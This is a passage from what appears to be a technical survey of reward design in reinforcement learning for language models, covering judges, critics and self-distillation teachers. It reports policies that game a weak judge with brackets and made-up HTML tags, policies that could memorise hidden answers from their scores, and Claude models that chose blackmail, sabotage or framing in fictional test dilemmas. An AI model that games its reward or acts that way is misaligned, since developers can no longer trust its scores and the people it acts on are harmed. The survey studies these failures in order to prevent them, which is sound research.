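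| Version of the reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reference, no first phase | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Reference, no first phase | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference and first phase (POLAR) | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The reference alone added 1.9 points with the small reward model and 1.0 with the larger one. The first phase added more, 3.2 points with the small model and 2.4 with the larger one.

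Imitating the same references left InternLM3-8B at 56.4, no better than before. For Qwen2.5 7B, imitation lowered the coding score from 79.2 to 72.9, while training with POLAR raised it to 81.2. Shi and colleagues found large gains from imitation, perhaps because their benchmarks measure which response a judge prefers, whereas many of Dou and colleagues' benchmarks test knowledge, maths and code. Imitation makes a policy reproduce text it might never have written, which can disturb skills it already has, while reinforcement learning only changes how likely the policy is to write the kinds of response it already produces.

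The two sizes of POLAR predicted which responses people prefer about equally well, but the Llama policy scored 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller. How well POLAR predicted preferences between fixed responses was therefore a poor guide to the results of training.

### Where an answer key adds little

These experiments had no exact answer key for comparison. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) provided one by training on maths problems with known answers. They wanted to know whether a judge without references could train a policy as well as the key does.

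Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a response without writing anything. The reward is the probability it gives to the option "the final answer is correct". The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results. They then *calibrate* the probabilities using 1,024 graded responses from other models, which means adjusting them so that about 80% of the responses with a reward of 0.8 are correct. During training, the judge never sees the reference answer.

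The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and only the reward differed between runs. In a separate experiment, it trained for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The table shows its accuracy after training on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems.

| Reward | After training on all problems | After training on hard problems |
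|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Calibrated judge, no reference | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus partial credit | – | 75.7% |

The random reward is an important control because Qwen models have sometimes improved at maths even when the reward was meaningless. Here the random reward had no clear effect.

On the full set of problems, the judge did as well as the key. The judge is about 15 times the size of the policy and can probably solve most of these problems itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that references help least on questions a judge can answer, so this result doesn't show that a judge no stronger than the policy could do without references.

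On the hard problems, the judge was too generous. It gave responses an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% of them were. It also recognised only 65% of the correct ones. Its reward in this experiment included partial credit:

reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

Here r is the probability that the final answer is correct, and progress is the judge's estimate of how much of the solution comes before the first error. A response with r = 0.2 whose first error the judge places halfway through gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. On average, correct responses got 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. This gap of 0.32 plays the same role as the discrimination J of a pass-or-fail judge. Grading with the answer key gives a gap of 1.

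The judge's shortfall of 1.2 points could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points behind the key to 0.5 ahead. Agnihotri and Kapoor think it is real because the policy also learned the training problems more slowly. Adding the judge's partial credit to the key gave the highest score, though its lead over the key alone is well within the noise. In that run, 42% to 51% of groups contained no correct response, and the policy would have learned nothing from them without partial credit.

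Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each setting once, on one small policy and only on maths. Testing the same checkpoint twice gave 73.9% and 74.85%, so differences of about a point mean little. Their company, FuturixAI, builds the judge.

### What the scores reveal

If the policy can work out a hidden answer from its scores, it may memorise the answer instead of learning how to find it. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information about the answer, and less if one verdict is more likely than the other.

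That is enough to reveal a multiple-choice answer. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two bits, and trying them one at a time takes 2.25 attempts on average. A policy that guesses at random 16 times has a 99% chance of choosing the right option at least once. The update then makes responses with that option more likely, whatever reasoning led to them. If the question comes up again in later rounds, the policy can earn full marks by associating it with the correct letter. Developers can detect this by shuffling the options or testing on new questions.

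The lease question is much harder to guess. The expense could be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 21,000, so identifying it takes about 14.4 bits. Sixteen random guesses have less than a 0.1% chance of including $7,875, and each rejection rules out only one of 21,001 possibilities. The policy has to calculate the figure at least occasionally before the reward can reinforce it, so the reward is more likely to reinforce a method. If the question is repeated many times, the policy could still memorise the figure once it has found it.

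More detailed scores reveal more about the reference answer. If the judge gave higher marks to closer figures, the policy could use the scores to find $7,875 without understanding leases. The three-item rubric for the lease question has six possible totals, so each score reveals up to 2.6 bits. In Shi and colleagues' second stage, the judge picked the best and worst of five responses. There are 20 ways to do this, so the judge's choices could reveal at most 4.3 bits about the references per request, or about 32 kilobytes over all 60,000 requests. The policy had already seen the full text of the references in the first stage.

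Written feedback can reveal the reference answer to the policy. For example, a judge that comments "the yearly charge should be $10,500" gives away most of the solution. If the policy sees that comment before trying again, success on the second attempt is weak evidence that it can solve the problem unaided.

Memorised answers can't explain the gains in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments. They drew 3,200 problems from a pool of 5,584 for the main runs and 1,600 from 1,758 for the hard-problem runs, so no problem had to appear twice. They also removed any training problem that matched a test problem. The policy also received little information from the verdicts. In 57% of groups, all eight responses were right or all eight were wrong, so those verdicts couldn't change the policy. If that share also held for the answer-key run, only about 11,000 of its 25,600 verdicts could have changed the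 policy, which is less than 1.5 kilobytes of information. That is too little to teach much new mathematics, so the training probably made the policy better at using what it already knew.

### Judges that hold a written specification

In safety training, the judge's extra information is often a *specification*, a document that describes how the model should behave. Unlike an answer key, which applies to one question, a specification applies to every future request of a certain kind. Developers therefore want the policy to learn its contents, but scores are a slow way to teach them.

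OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models for safety. In the first stage, a model received each request with the relevant safety specification and wrote its reasoning and a response. The developers then trained the model to produce the same reasoning and response without the specification in the prompt. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that could read the specification scoring the responses.

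By the second stage, the policy had already learned what the specification said. OpenAI chose this design because earlier methods used specifications only to produce labels or scores, which left the model to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". The company blamed this for inefficient use of data and for models that misjudged which requests were safe.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the judge scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the older method rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The new method uses two reward models, each with a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies their scores:

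reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score measures how well the response complies with the specification. If someone asks for exact instructions for igniting fireworks remotely, full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A response that leaves out the figures but points to safety standards and licensed professionals might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

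Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one by each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts. The new method made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the request was clearly harmless or malicious. Among safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because bare refusals score low. The experiment compares two ways of scoring, so it doesn't measure how much the judge gains from having the specification. More recently, OpenAI listed changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the reasons that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor.

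Anthropic publishes the specification for its Claude models as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) and says it plays a crucial role in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of conveying such principles. Its tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of cases.

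First, they had a judge select about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted a similar temptation, and trained the model to imitate them, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training, and the rate fell to about 3%. Every transcript in both sets showed the right action, but in the second set the model also explained the reasons for it. Most of these experiments used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts with rewards.

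Examples of good behaviour can also support more than one interpretation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before training them on such examples. Two models trained on identical examples developed different values, depending on which specification their earlier documents described. The same ambiguity arises when a policy learns only from a judge's scores, because several rules can fit all the scores it receives.

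### Gaming a judge that has the answer

Giving the judge a correct reference makes it much harder for the policy to earn reward with persuasive wrong answers, the simplest kind of reward hacking. The policy can still exploit errors in how the judge reads a response or compares it with the reference.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of the first problem. The researchers trained a policy on school maths problems with a small language model as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had learned to fool the judge by filling its responses with brackets and made-up HTML tags. A reference answer wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a judge confused by such symbols may not compare the response with the reference properly.

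Two remedies reduced the problem. One was the usual penalty for moving far from the starting policy. The other was gradient regularization, which steers training away from regions where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the objective. A weak judge with gradient regularization gave results as good as a stronger judge without it. The researchers warn that the method could itself cause reward hacking for some reward functions.

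References also give the policy new ways to earn reward without answering well. If the reward depends on similarity to a reference, the policy can learn to imitate the references' typical length, layout and vocabulary without matching their substance. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) scores open-ended writing by checking for key points taken from a reference, such as names and keywords, and by running small programs that test length and format. These checks are consistent and take little compute, but a response could contain every keyword and still make no sense. RefEval's rule against extra material discourages padding, but it may also teach the policy to leave out whatever the references omit.

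A rubric can subtract points for tricks, but only those its developers have already thought of. In the common formula that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes, these penalties reduce the points a response earns but not the maximum. For example, if the lease rubric gave a weight of −2 to "gives more than one final figure", a response that listed the right answer among several guesses would score 3/5 instead of 5/5.

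To detect gaming, developers need a measure of success that doesn't affect the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every training response against the answer key but did not use the result for training. In the main run, their judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, without the widening gap that reward hacking would cause. The policy's responses grew by about a quarter, but they grew just as much in the run that used the key, so the growth doesn't suggest padding to please the judge. However, these runs lasted at most 100 steps, while DeepSeek's lasted 10,400, which gives a policy far more time to find a weakness.

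When there is no answer key, a second judge can serve as a rough check. *QUEST* replaced its judge with a model from another company and had it rank the same three reports for each of 45 tasks. The two judges gave identical rankings for 28 tasks (62%, compared with 17% expected by chance) and never gave opposite ones. This agreement makes it less likely that the rankings depend on one judge's quirks, but it can't reveal errors that both judges share.

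### Tasks without references

There is some evidence, though only within mathematics, that training on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, the policy trained with the answer key gained 3.4 points on 60 problems from AIME, a harder competition that was not part of its training.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found much wider transfer. They added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. On 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and medical advice, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Many of the evaluations used subjects and grading methods absent from the training.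 When the researchers trained the traits only in conversations about health, the model improved on tests unrelated to health. When they left out health and science, it still improved on health questions scored with physicians' rubrics.

Kutasov and colleagues report that training Claude on dilemmas closely resembling the test greatly reduced bad behaviour on that test, but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical problem improved results on both the test and an audit. It matched the best results from the dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

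The difference may come from what the training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas all had the same structure, so a model could do well by recognising it and declining the temptation. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a range of traits in varied situations, and even their health-only training required the same honesty and caution that other subjects do. If so, training with a reference answer is more likely to teach skills that transfer if it rewards a method that works elsewhere than if it rewards a response specific to one type of question.

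These experiments don't establish how much the judge's extra information contributes to transfer. To find out, one would need to train two policies on the same solved problems, one with a judge that has the references and one with a judge that doesn't, then test both policies in a field where neither judge has references.

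## Giving the reference to the critic or a teacher instead

When the judge has the reference answer, the answer affects the policy through the reward. Developers can instead give the answer to a *critic*, a model that predicts the reward while the policy is still writing, or to a *teacher*, a model whose word choices the policy learns to imitate. In each case, the policy receives only the question. An error in the judge or teacher can change what the policy learns, but if the critic is used correctly, an error in it only slows learning.

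### What a critic adds

The number an algorithm subtracts from the reward is its *baseline*. In group-based training the baseline is the group's average, so every token (a word or word fragment) in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it mattered to the result. A critic makes a new prediction at each token:

advantage of a token = final reward − critic's prediction from the text before that token

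Suppose a response to the lease question is correct and earns a reward of 1. Before the policy chooses which payments to add up, the critic might predict a reward of 0.3. Once the response has spread the whole $21,000 over two years, the prediction might rise to 0.9. The first token of that choice then has an advantage of 0.7, while the tokens of routine arithmetic afterwards have an advantage of only 0.1. A critic also lets developers train on a single response per question, because they no longer need to compare it with a group of others.

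### Why subtracting a prediction is safe

For each token, the update moves the weights in the direction that makes that token more likely, multiplied by its advantage. Take a very simple policy with one weight and two possible next tokens. It writes "21,000" with probability 0.25 and "12,000" with probability 0.75, and raising the weight makes "21,000" more likely. If the probability is a logistic function of the weight, the direction is +0.75 when the policy writes "21,000" and −0.25 when it writes "12,000". The average direction is

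0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.25) = 0

The same is true of any policy. Let h be the text so far, y the next token, and ∇ the direction of change in the weights. Since p × ∇log p = ∇p, and the probabilities always sum to 1,

Σ p(y | h) ∇log p(y | h) = Σ ∇p(y | h) = ∇1 = 0

A baseline that has the same value whichever token comes next is therefore multiplied by zero on average. Suppose responses that continue with "21,000" succeed 90% of the time and other responses succeed 10% of the time. Without a baseline, the average update is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.15. With a baseline of 0.3, the average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 become advantages of 0.6 and −0.2, and the average update is still 0.15.

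Now suppose the critic knew which token came next. It would predict 0.9 after "21,000" and 0.1 after "12,000", the average advantage of each token would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Venkatraman and colleagues give a condition that rules this out: any extra information z must be independent of the next token, given the text so far. The average then splits into two factors, and the second is zero:

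average of b(h, z) × ∇log p(y | h) = (average of b(h, z)) × (average of ∇log p(y | h)) = 0

A fixed reference answer meets the condition, because nothing the policy writes can change it. The other responses to the same question and their rewards also meet it, because the policy wrote those responses separately. The response's own reward, its later tokens and the error messages from running its code do not meet it.

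### How much noise a reference can remove

Suppose half of the policy's partial solutions to the lease question go on to succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that can't distinguish the two halves predicts 0.5 for all of them, so every advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 and the variance is 0.25. A critic with the worked solution can distinguish the correct yearly charge of $10,500 from the incorrect $12,000. It predicts 0.9 for one half and 0.1 for the other, which reduces the variance to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

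At that level, the average of 36 advantages varies as little as the average of 100 did before. The benefit in training may be larger or smaller, because the noise in an update also depends on how strongly each token affects the weights.

A mistaken reference could lead the critic to predict 0.1 for the good partial solutions and 0.9 for the bad ones. The variance would then rise to 0.73, almost three times its value without a reference. The policy would need many more responses to learn the same thing, but the average update would still point towards the responses that earn reward.

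Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that the question already determines the reference answer, so an ideal critic would make the same predictions without it. But a real critic can't solve every question, and the reference makes the prediction easier to learn. The pathologist's report in Vapnik's example has the same role.

### Critics for language models

Venkatraman and colleagues compared three baselines while training a four-billion-parameter policy: the group average, an ordinary critic, and a critic with extra information.

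| Task | What the policy does | What the critic received | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Solves automatically generated puzzles | The correct answer | 2 |
| CodeIO | Predicts a program's output, or finds an input that would produce it | The three other responses in the group and their rewards | 3 |
| Sudoku | Fills in one cell per turn | The solved grid | 3 |

The critic with extra information led to the highest reward on every task, and its advantage over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to predict whether a half-filled grid will end up correct, while a critic with the solved grid only has to look for wrong entries. The ordinary critic did worse than the group average on this task. On Reasoning Gym, the gain was small when the policy wrote eight responses per puzzle. When it wrote one, the two critics performed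 about equally well for much of the training, until the policy trained with the ordinary critic stopped improving. The CodeIO result shows that a critic can benefit from extra information even when nobody has written a reference.

These are rewards during training, not scores on a separate test. The two critics used the same hardware, but both needed two more eight-GPU machines than the group average did, which doubled the hardware for Reasoning Gym.

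Venkatraman and colleagues also tried blending an ordinary critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the others + ρ × critic's prediction

The weight ρ starts at 0 and can rise as the critic improves. The algorithm fits ρ to the rewards in one batch and uses it only in the next, because a baseline fitted to the current rewards would break the independence condition. The blend beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested but fell short of the group average on Sudoku.

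Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on only 1,460 maths problems, all of which it could already solve. Over 1,500 rounds of 1,024 responses, the model attempted each problem about 1,050 times. When the critic had the reference answers, the policy's reward rose faster. Its score on the AIME 2025 competition, which was not part of the training, also rose faster at first but began to fall sooner, probably because learning faster made the policy overfit to the training problems earlier.

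With about 40,300 problems, the reference answers sped up training and improved the AIME score. Official solutions gave a modest improvement, though only about 7,300 of the problems had one. In a third experiment, a judge scored open-ended responses against a rubric for each request. Giving the critic the same rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy.

### When predictions replace the reward

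A critic's errors leave the average update unchanged only if the algorithm subtracts the critic's predictions from the actual final reward. Many algorithms also replace part of that reward with the critic's later predictions, which reduces noise further but allows the critic's errors to change the average update.

The setting λ controls the mixture, and λ = 1 uses only the final reward. In a 500-token response, λ = 0.99 gives the final reward less than 1% of its full weight in the first token's advantage. Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments. In a separate test on Reasoning Gym, a λ of about 0.99989, which keeps about 40% of the final reward's weight over 8,192 tokens, produced clearly higher rewards with both kinds of critic. Qi and colleagues used values below 1 in the experiments where the critic had the reference answers, so the guarantee does not strictly apply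 to their results.

The idea of a better-informed critic comes from robotics. In 2017, researchers trained robots in simulation with a critic that received the exact positions of all the objects, while the policy received only camera images. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed what can go wrong if such a critic has the hidden state of the world but not the history of what the policy has seen and done.

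One test problem has a fork in the road, with heaven on one side and hell on the other. The policy can first visit a priest to find out which is which. Suppose a policy that has visited the priest always chooses correctly, one that hasn't is right half the time, and half of all arrivals at the fork have made the visit. If heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, arriving at the fork is worth 1 after a visit and 0.5 without one. A critic given only the locations of heaven and the policy has to assign both cases the same value, 0.75. If that value is used in place of the later reward, visiting the priest appears to make no difference.

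Baisero and Amato fix this by giving the critic both the history and the hidden state. They prove that its ideal predictions are then correct on average. On eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each, a critic given only the state matched the best method on just one. Only the critic given both solved the two heaven-and-hell tasks. The language model critics described above avoid this problem because they receive the text so far along with the reference.

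### Learning from a teacher with the answer

A critic can reduce noise, but the policy still learns only from the rewards of the responses it writes. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the policy, called the student, writes a response from the question alone. A copy of the same model, called the teacher, receives extra information in its prompt and calculates the probability it gives each token at each point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is a form of generalized distillation in which the student trains on its own responses.

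Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show that the update has the same form as ordinary reinforcement learning, with a different advantage for each possible token y:

advantage = log(teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y)

Suppose the student has written "the yearly charge is" and gives $12,000 a probability of 0.6 and $10,500 a probability of 0.1. With the worked solution in its prompt, the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.8. The advantages are −2.5 for $12,000 and +2.1 for $10,500. The student can learn from this even if it wrote $12,000 in every response, in which case group-based training would provide no signal. The teacher also shows where the mistake is, whereas a judge's score covers the whole response.

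In their coding experiments, Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program if the student had written one in another attempt. None of this came from a human reference. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 131 programming problems raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%. Group-based training reached 41.2%, and their method matched that with a quarter as many responses. The final check used the same problems as training, with all of their tests instead of half, so these scores don't measure performance on new problems.

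Averaging the teacher's advantages into one number per response separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of having an advantage for each token. This version still beat group-based training, but by less than the full method did. The benefit also depended on model size. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, self-distillation did worse than group-based training, probably because a small model is bad at spotting its own mistakes even with feedback.

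Training can also become unstable, depending on how the teacher is updated. When the teacher was always an exact copy of the current student, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start of training and about 50% with one that changed slowly.

### What the student can't reproduce

Self-distillation trains the student to resemble the teacher, whether or not that earns the most reward. Hübotter and colleagues accept advantages that are biased with respect to expected reward in exchange for less noise. Mixing in advantages from ordinary rewards helped their smallest model but slightly hurt the eight-billion-parameter one.

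Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, keep the reward and subtract a penalty for differing from the teacher:

average reward − β × KL(student, teacher)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. If the student could match the teacher on each question separately, its best probability for each response would be proportional to the teacher's probability × exp(reward / β). Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.2 to a correct response with a reward of 1, and 0.8 to a wrong response with a reward of 0. The ideal student would write the correct response about 40% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1.

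A teacher that is always right can also mislead the student by skipping work that the student needs to do. For example, two lease questions might look alike until someone does the calculation, but one has answer A and the other has answer B. A teacher with the answer has little reason to calculate. Suppose it states the right answer immediately 90% of the time, calculates first 9% of the time, and states the other answer 1% of the time.

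The student can't tell which question it has, so it can only compromise between the two teachers. The compromise with the lowest average KL is to state A 34% of the time, state B 34% of the time and calculate 32% of the time. If calculating gives the right answer 80% of the time and guessing 50%, the student will be right about 60% of the time. A student trained only on reward would learn to calculate every time and be right 80% of the time.

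Penaloza and colleagues saw a mild version of this. The teacher and student disagreed very strongly on a few tokens that referred to the extra information, such as the word "hint". The researchers added a penalty for such words, but it made little difference to the final results.

Their policies learned to plan trips and handle customer service requests with software tools. The extra information came from a much larger model's successful attempts at the same tasks. Depending on the experiment, it was a full list of that model's actions, only the names of the tools it used, or a summary written as a hint. In their main method, the teacher uses this information to write the responses, and the teacher and student train together so that their behavior stays similar. The table shows the success rate of an eight-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

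| Training | Trip planning | Retail customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitation of the larger model and its reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Reward and self-distillation on the student's responses | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| Joint training on the teacher's responses | 41.1% | 30.6% |

Plain reinforcement learning was the only method that did not use the larger model's attempts, so comparing it with the others does not isolate the benefit of having a teacher. Joint training and its variants generally did worse when the extra information made the teacher behave very differently from the student. Self-distillation on the student's own responses usually did best with the most detailed information, but on the retail tasks the full list of actions gave the eight-billion-parameter model its worst result.

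When the extra information was just the names of the tools, the teacher learned to ignore it, and training only the teacher while relying on the shared weights to improve the student did worse than plain reinforcement learning.

### How much the reference itself contributes

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested a teacher with no reference. The teacher could still improve the student because it was in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student practised answering directly. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it in thinking mode, where its accuracy started at about 80%.

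| What the teacher received | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The final answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The main idea and the answer | 76 | 2.15 |
| The key steps and the answer | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning and the answer | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

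More than half of even the largest gain occurred without a reference. Of the six kinds of reference tested, only the polished solution showed some sign of increasing the gain, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. In a second model, the complete reasoning added two points halfway through training. By the end, that model's accuracy had fallen below its starting level with or without a reference, although the drop was smaller with the complete reasoning.

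The student's responses affected the results more than the reference did. When the student also practised in thinking mode, both models got worse with the same references. These responses were much longer, and the training covered only their first 1,024 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the harm.

### Training a judge with a hidden rubric

The student can also be a judge. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains judges to compare two responses by writing their own criteria, giving a verdict on each and then choosing a winner. During training, a copy of the judge acts as the teacher and receives a good rubric for the same comparison. The finished judge works without being given one. Because the judge also learns from labelled examples, this method is the closest of these to Vapnik's framework.

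Training gives each token the judge writes a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how the rubric changes the token's probability. The weight is 0.97 if the rubric doubles the probability and 0.03 if it halves it, so the judge learns mostly from the parts of its evaluation that the rubric supports. A second model checks the verdict on each criterion separately, so that the judge can't get full reward by picking a winner and then inventing reasons for it.

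Chen and colleagues removed the hidden rubric from training to measure its effect. For a judge with four billion parameters, the average score on two benchmarks fell from 79.7 to 78.9, almost entirely because the RewardBench score fell from 85.3 to 83.9. Removing the rubric had a larger effect on the judge's criteria, whose score for matching criteria taken from human feedback fell from 35.25 to 28.76. Judges trained only to pick the right winner scored 27.43 on this measure, lower than before that training, although they had become better at picking winners.

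The rubrics came from a far larger model, so some of the gain may be ordinary distillation. Training with the hidden rubric can teach the judge to check, for example, whether an expense covers the right period, but it can't give the judge the answers to new questions.

### A wrong reference in each role

Suppose the reference for the lease question wrongly gives an expense of $9,000. A judge that follows it rewards $9,000, so the policy learns the mistake if it ever writes that figure. A teacher with the same reference can raise the probability of $9,000 even if the policy has never written it. A critic with that reference makes worse predictions, but if λ = 1 and the reward comes from a judge with the correct answer, $7,875, the average update still favours the correct answer.

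| Recipient | Use of the reference | Effect of a wrong reference | Risk with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Sets the reward | Rewards the wrong answer | The policy exploits errors in the comparison |
| Critic | Predicts the reward | Adds noise, and adds bias if predictions replace the reward | The policy overfits a small dataset sooner |
| Teacher | Supplies probabilities to imitate | Teaches the wrong answer directly | The policy learns to skip reasoning it needs |

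Giving the reference to the critic is the safest of the three options, but unlike a judge or a teacher, the critic can't use feedback on the finished response, such as a failed test. It also doesn't protect the policy from a wrong reference if the judge uses the same one. In Qi and colleagues' maths experiments, the same reference answers set the reward and informed the critic, so any mistake in them would have reached the policy through the reward.
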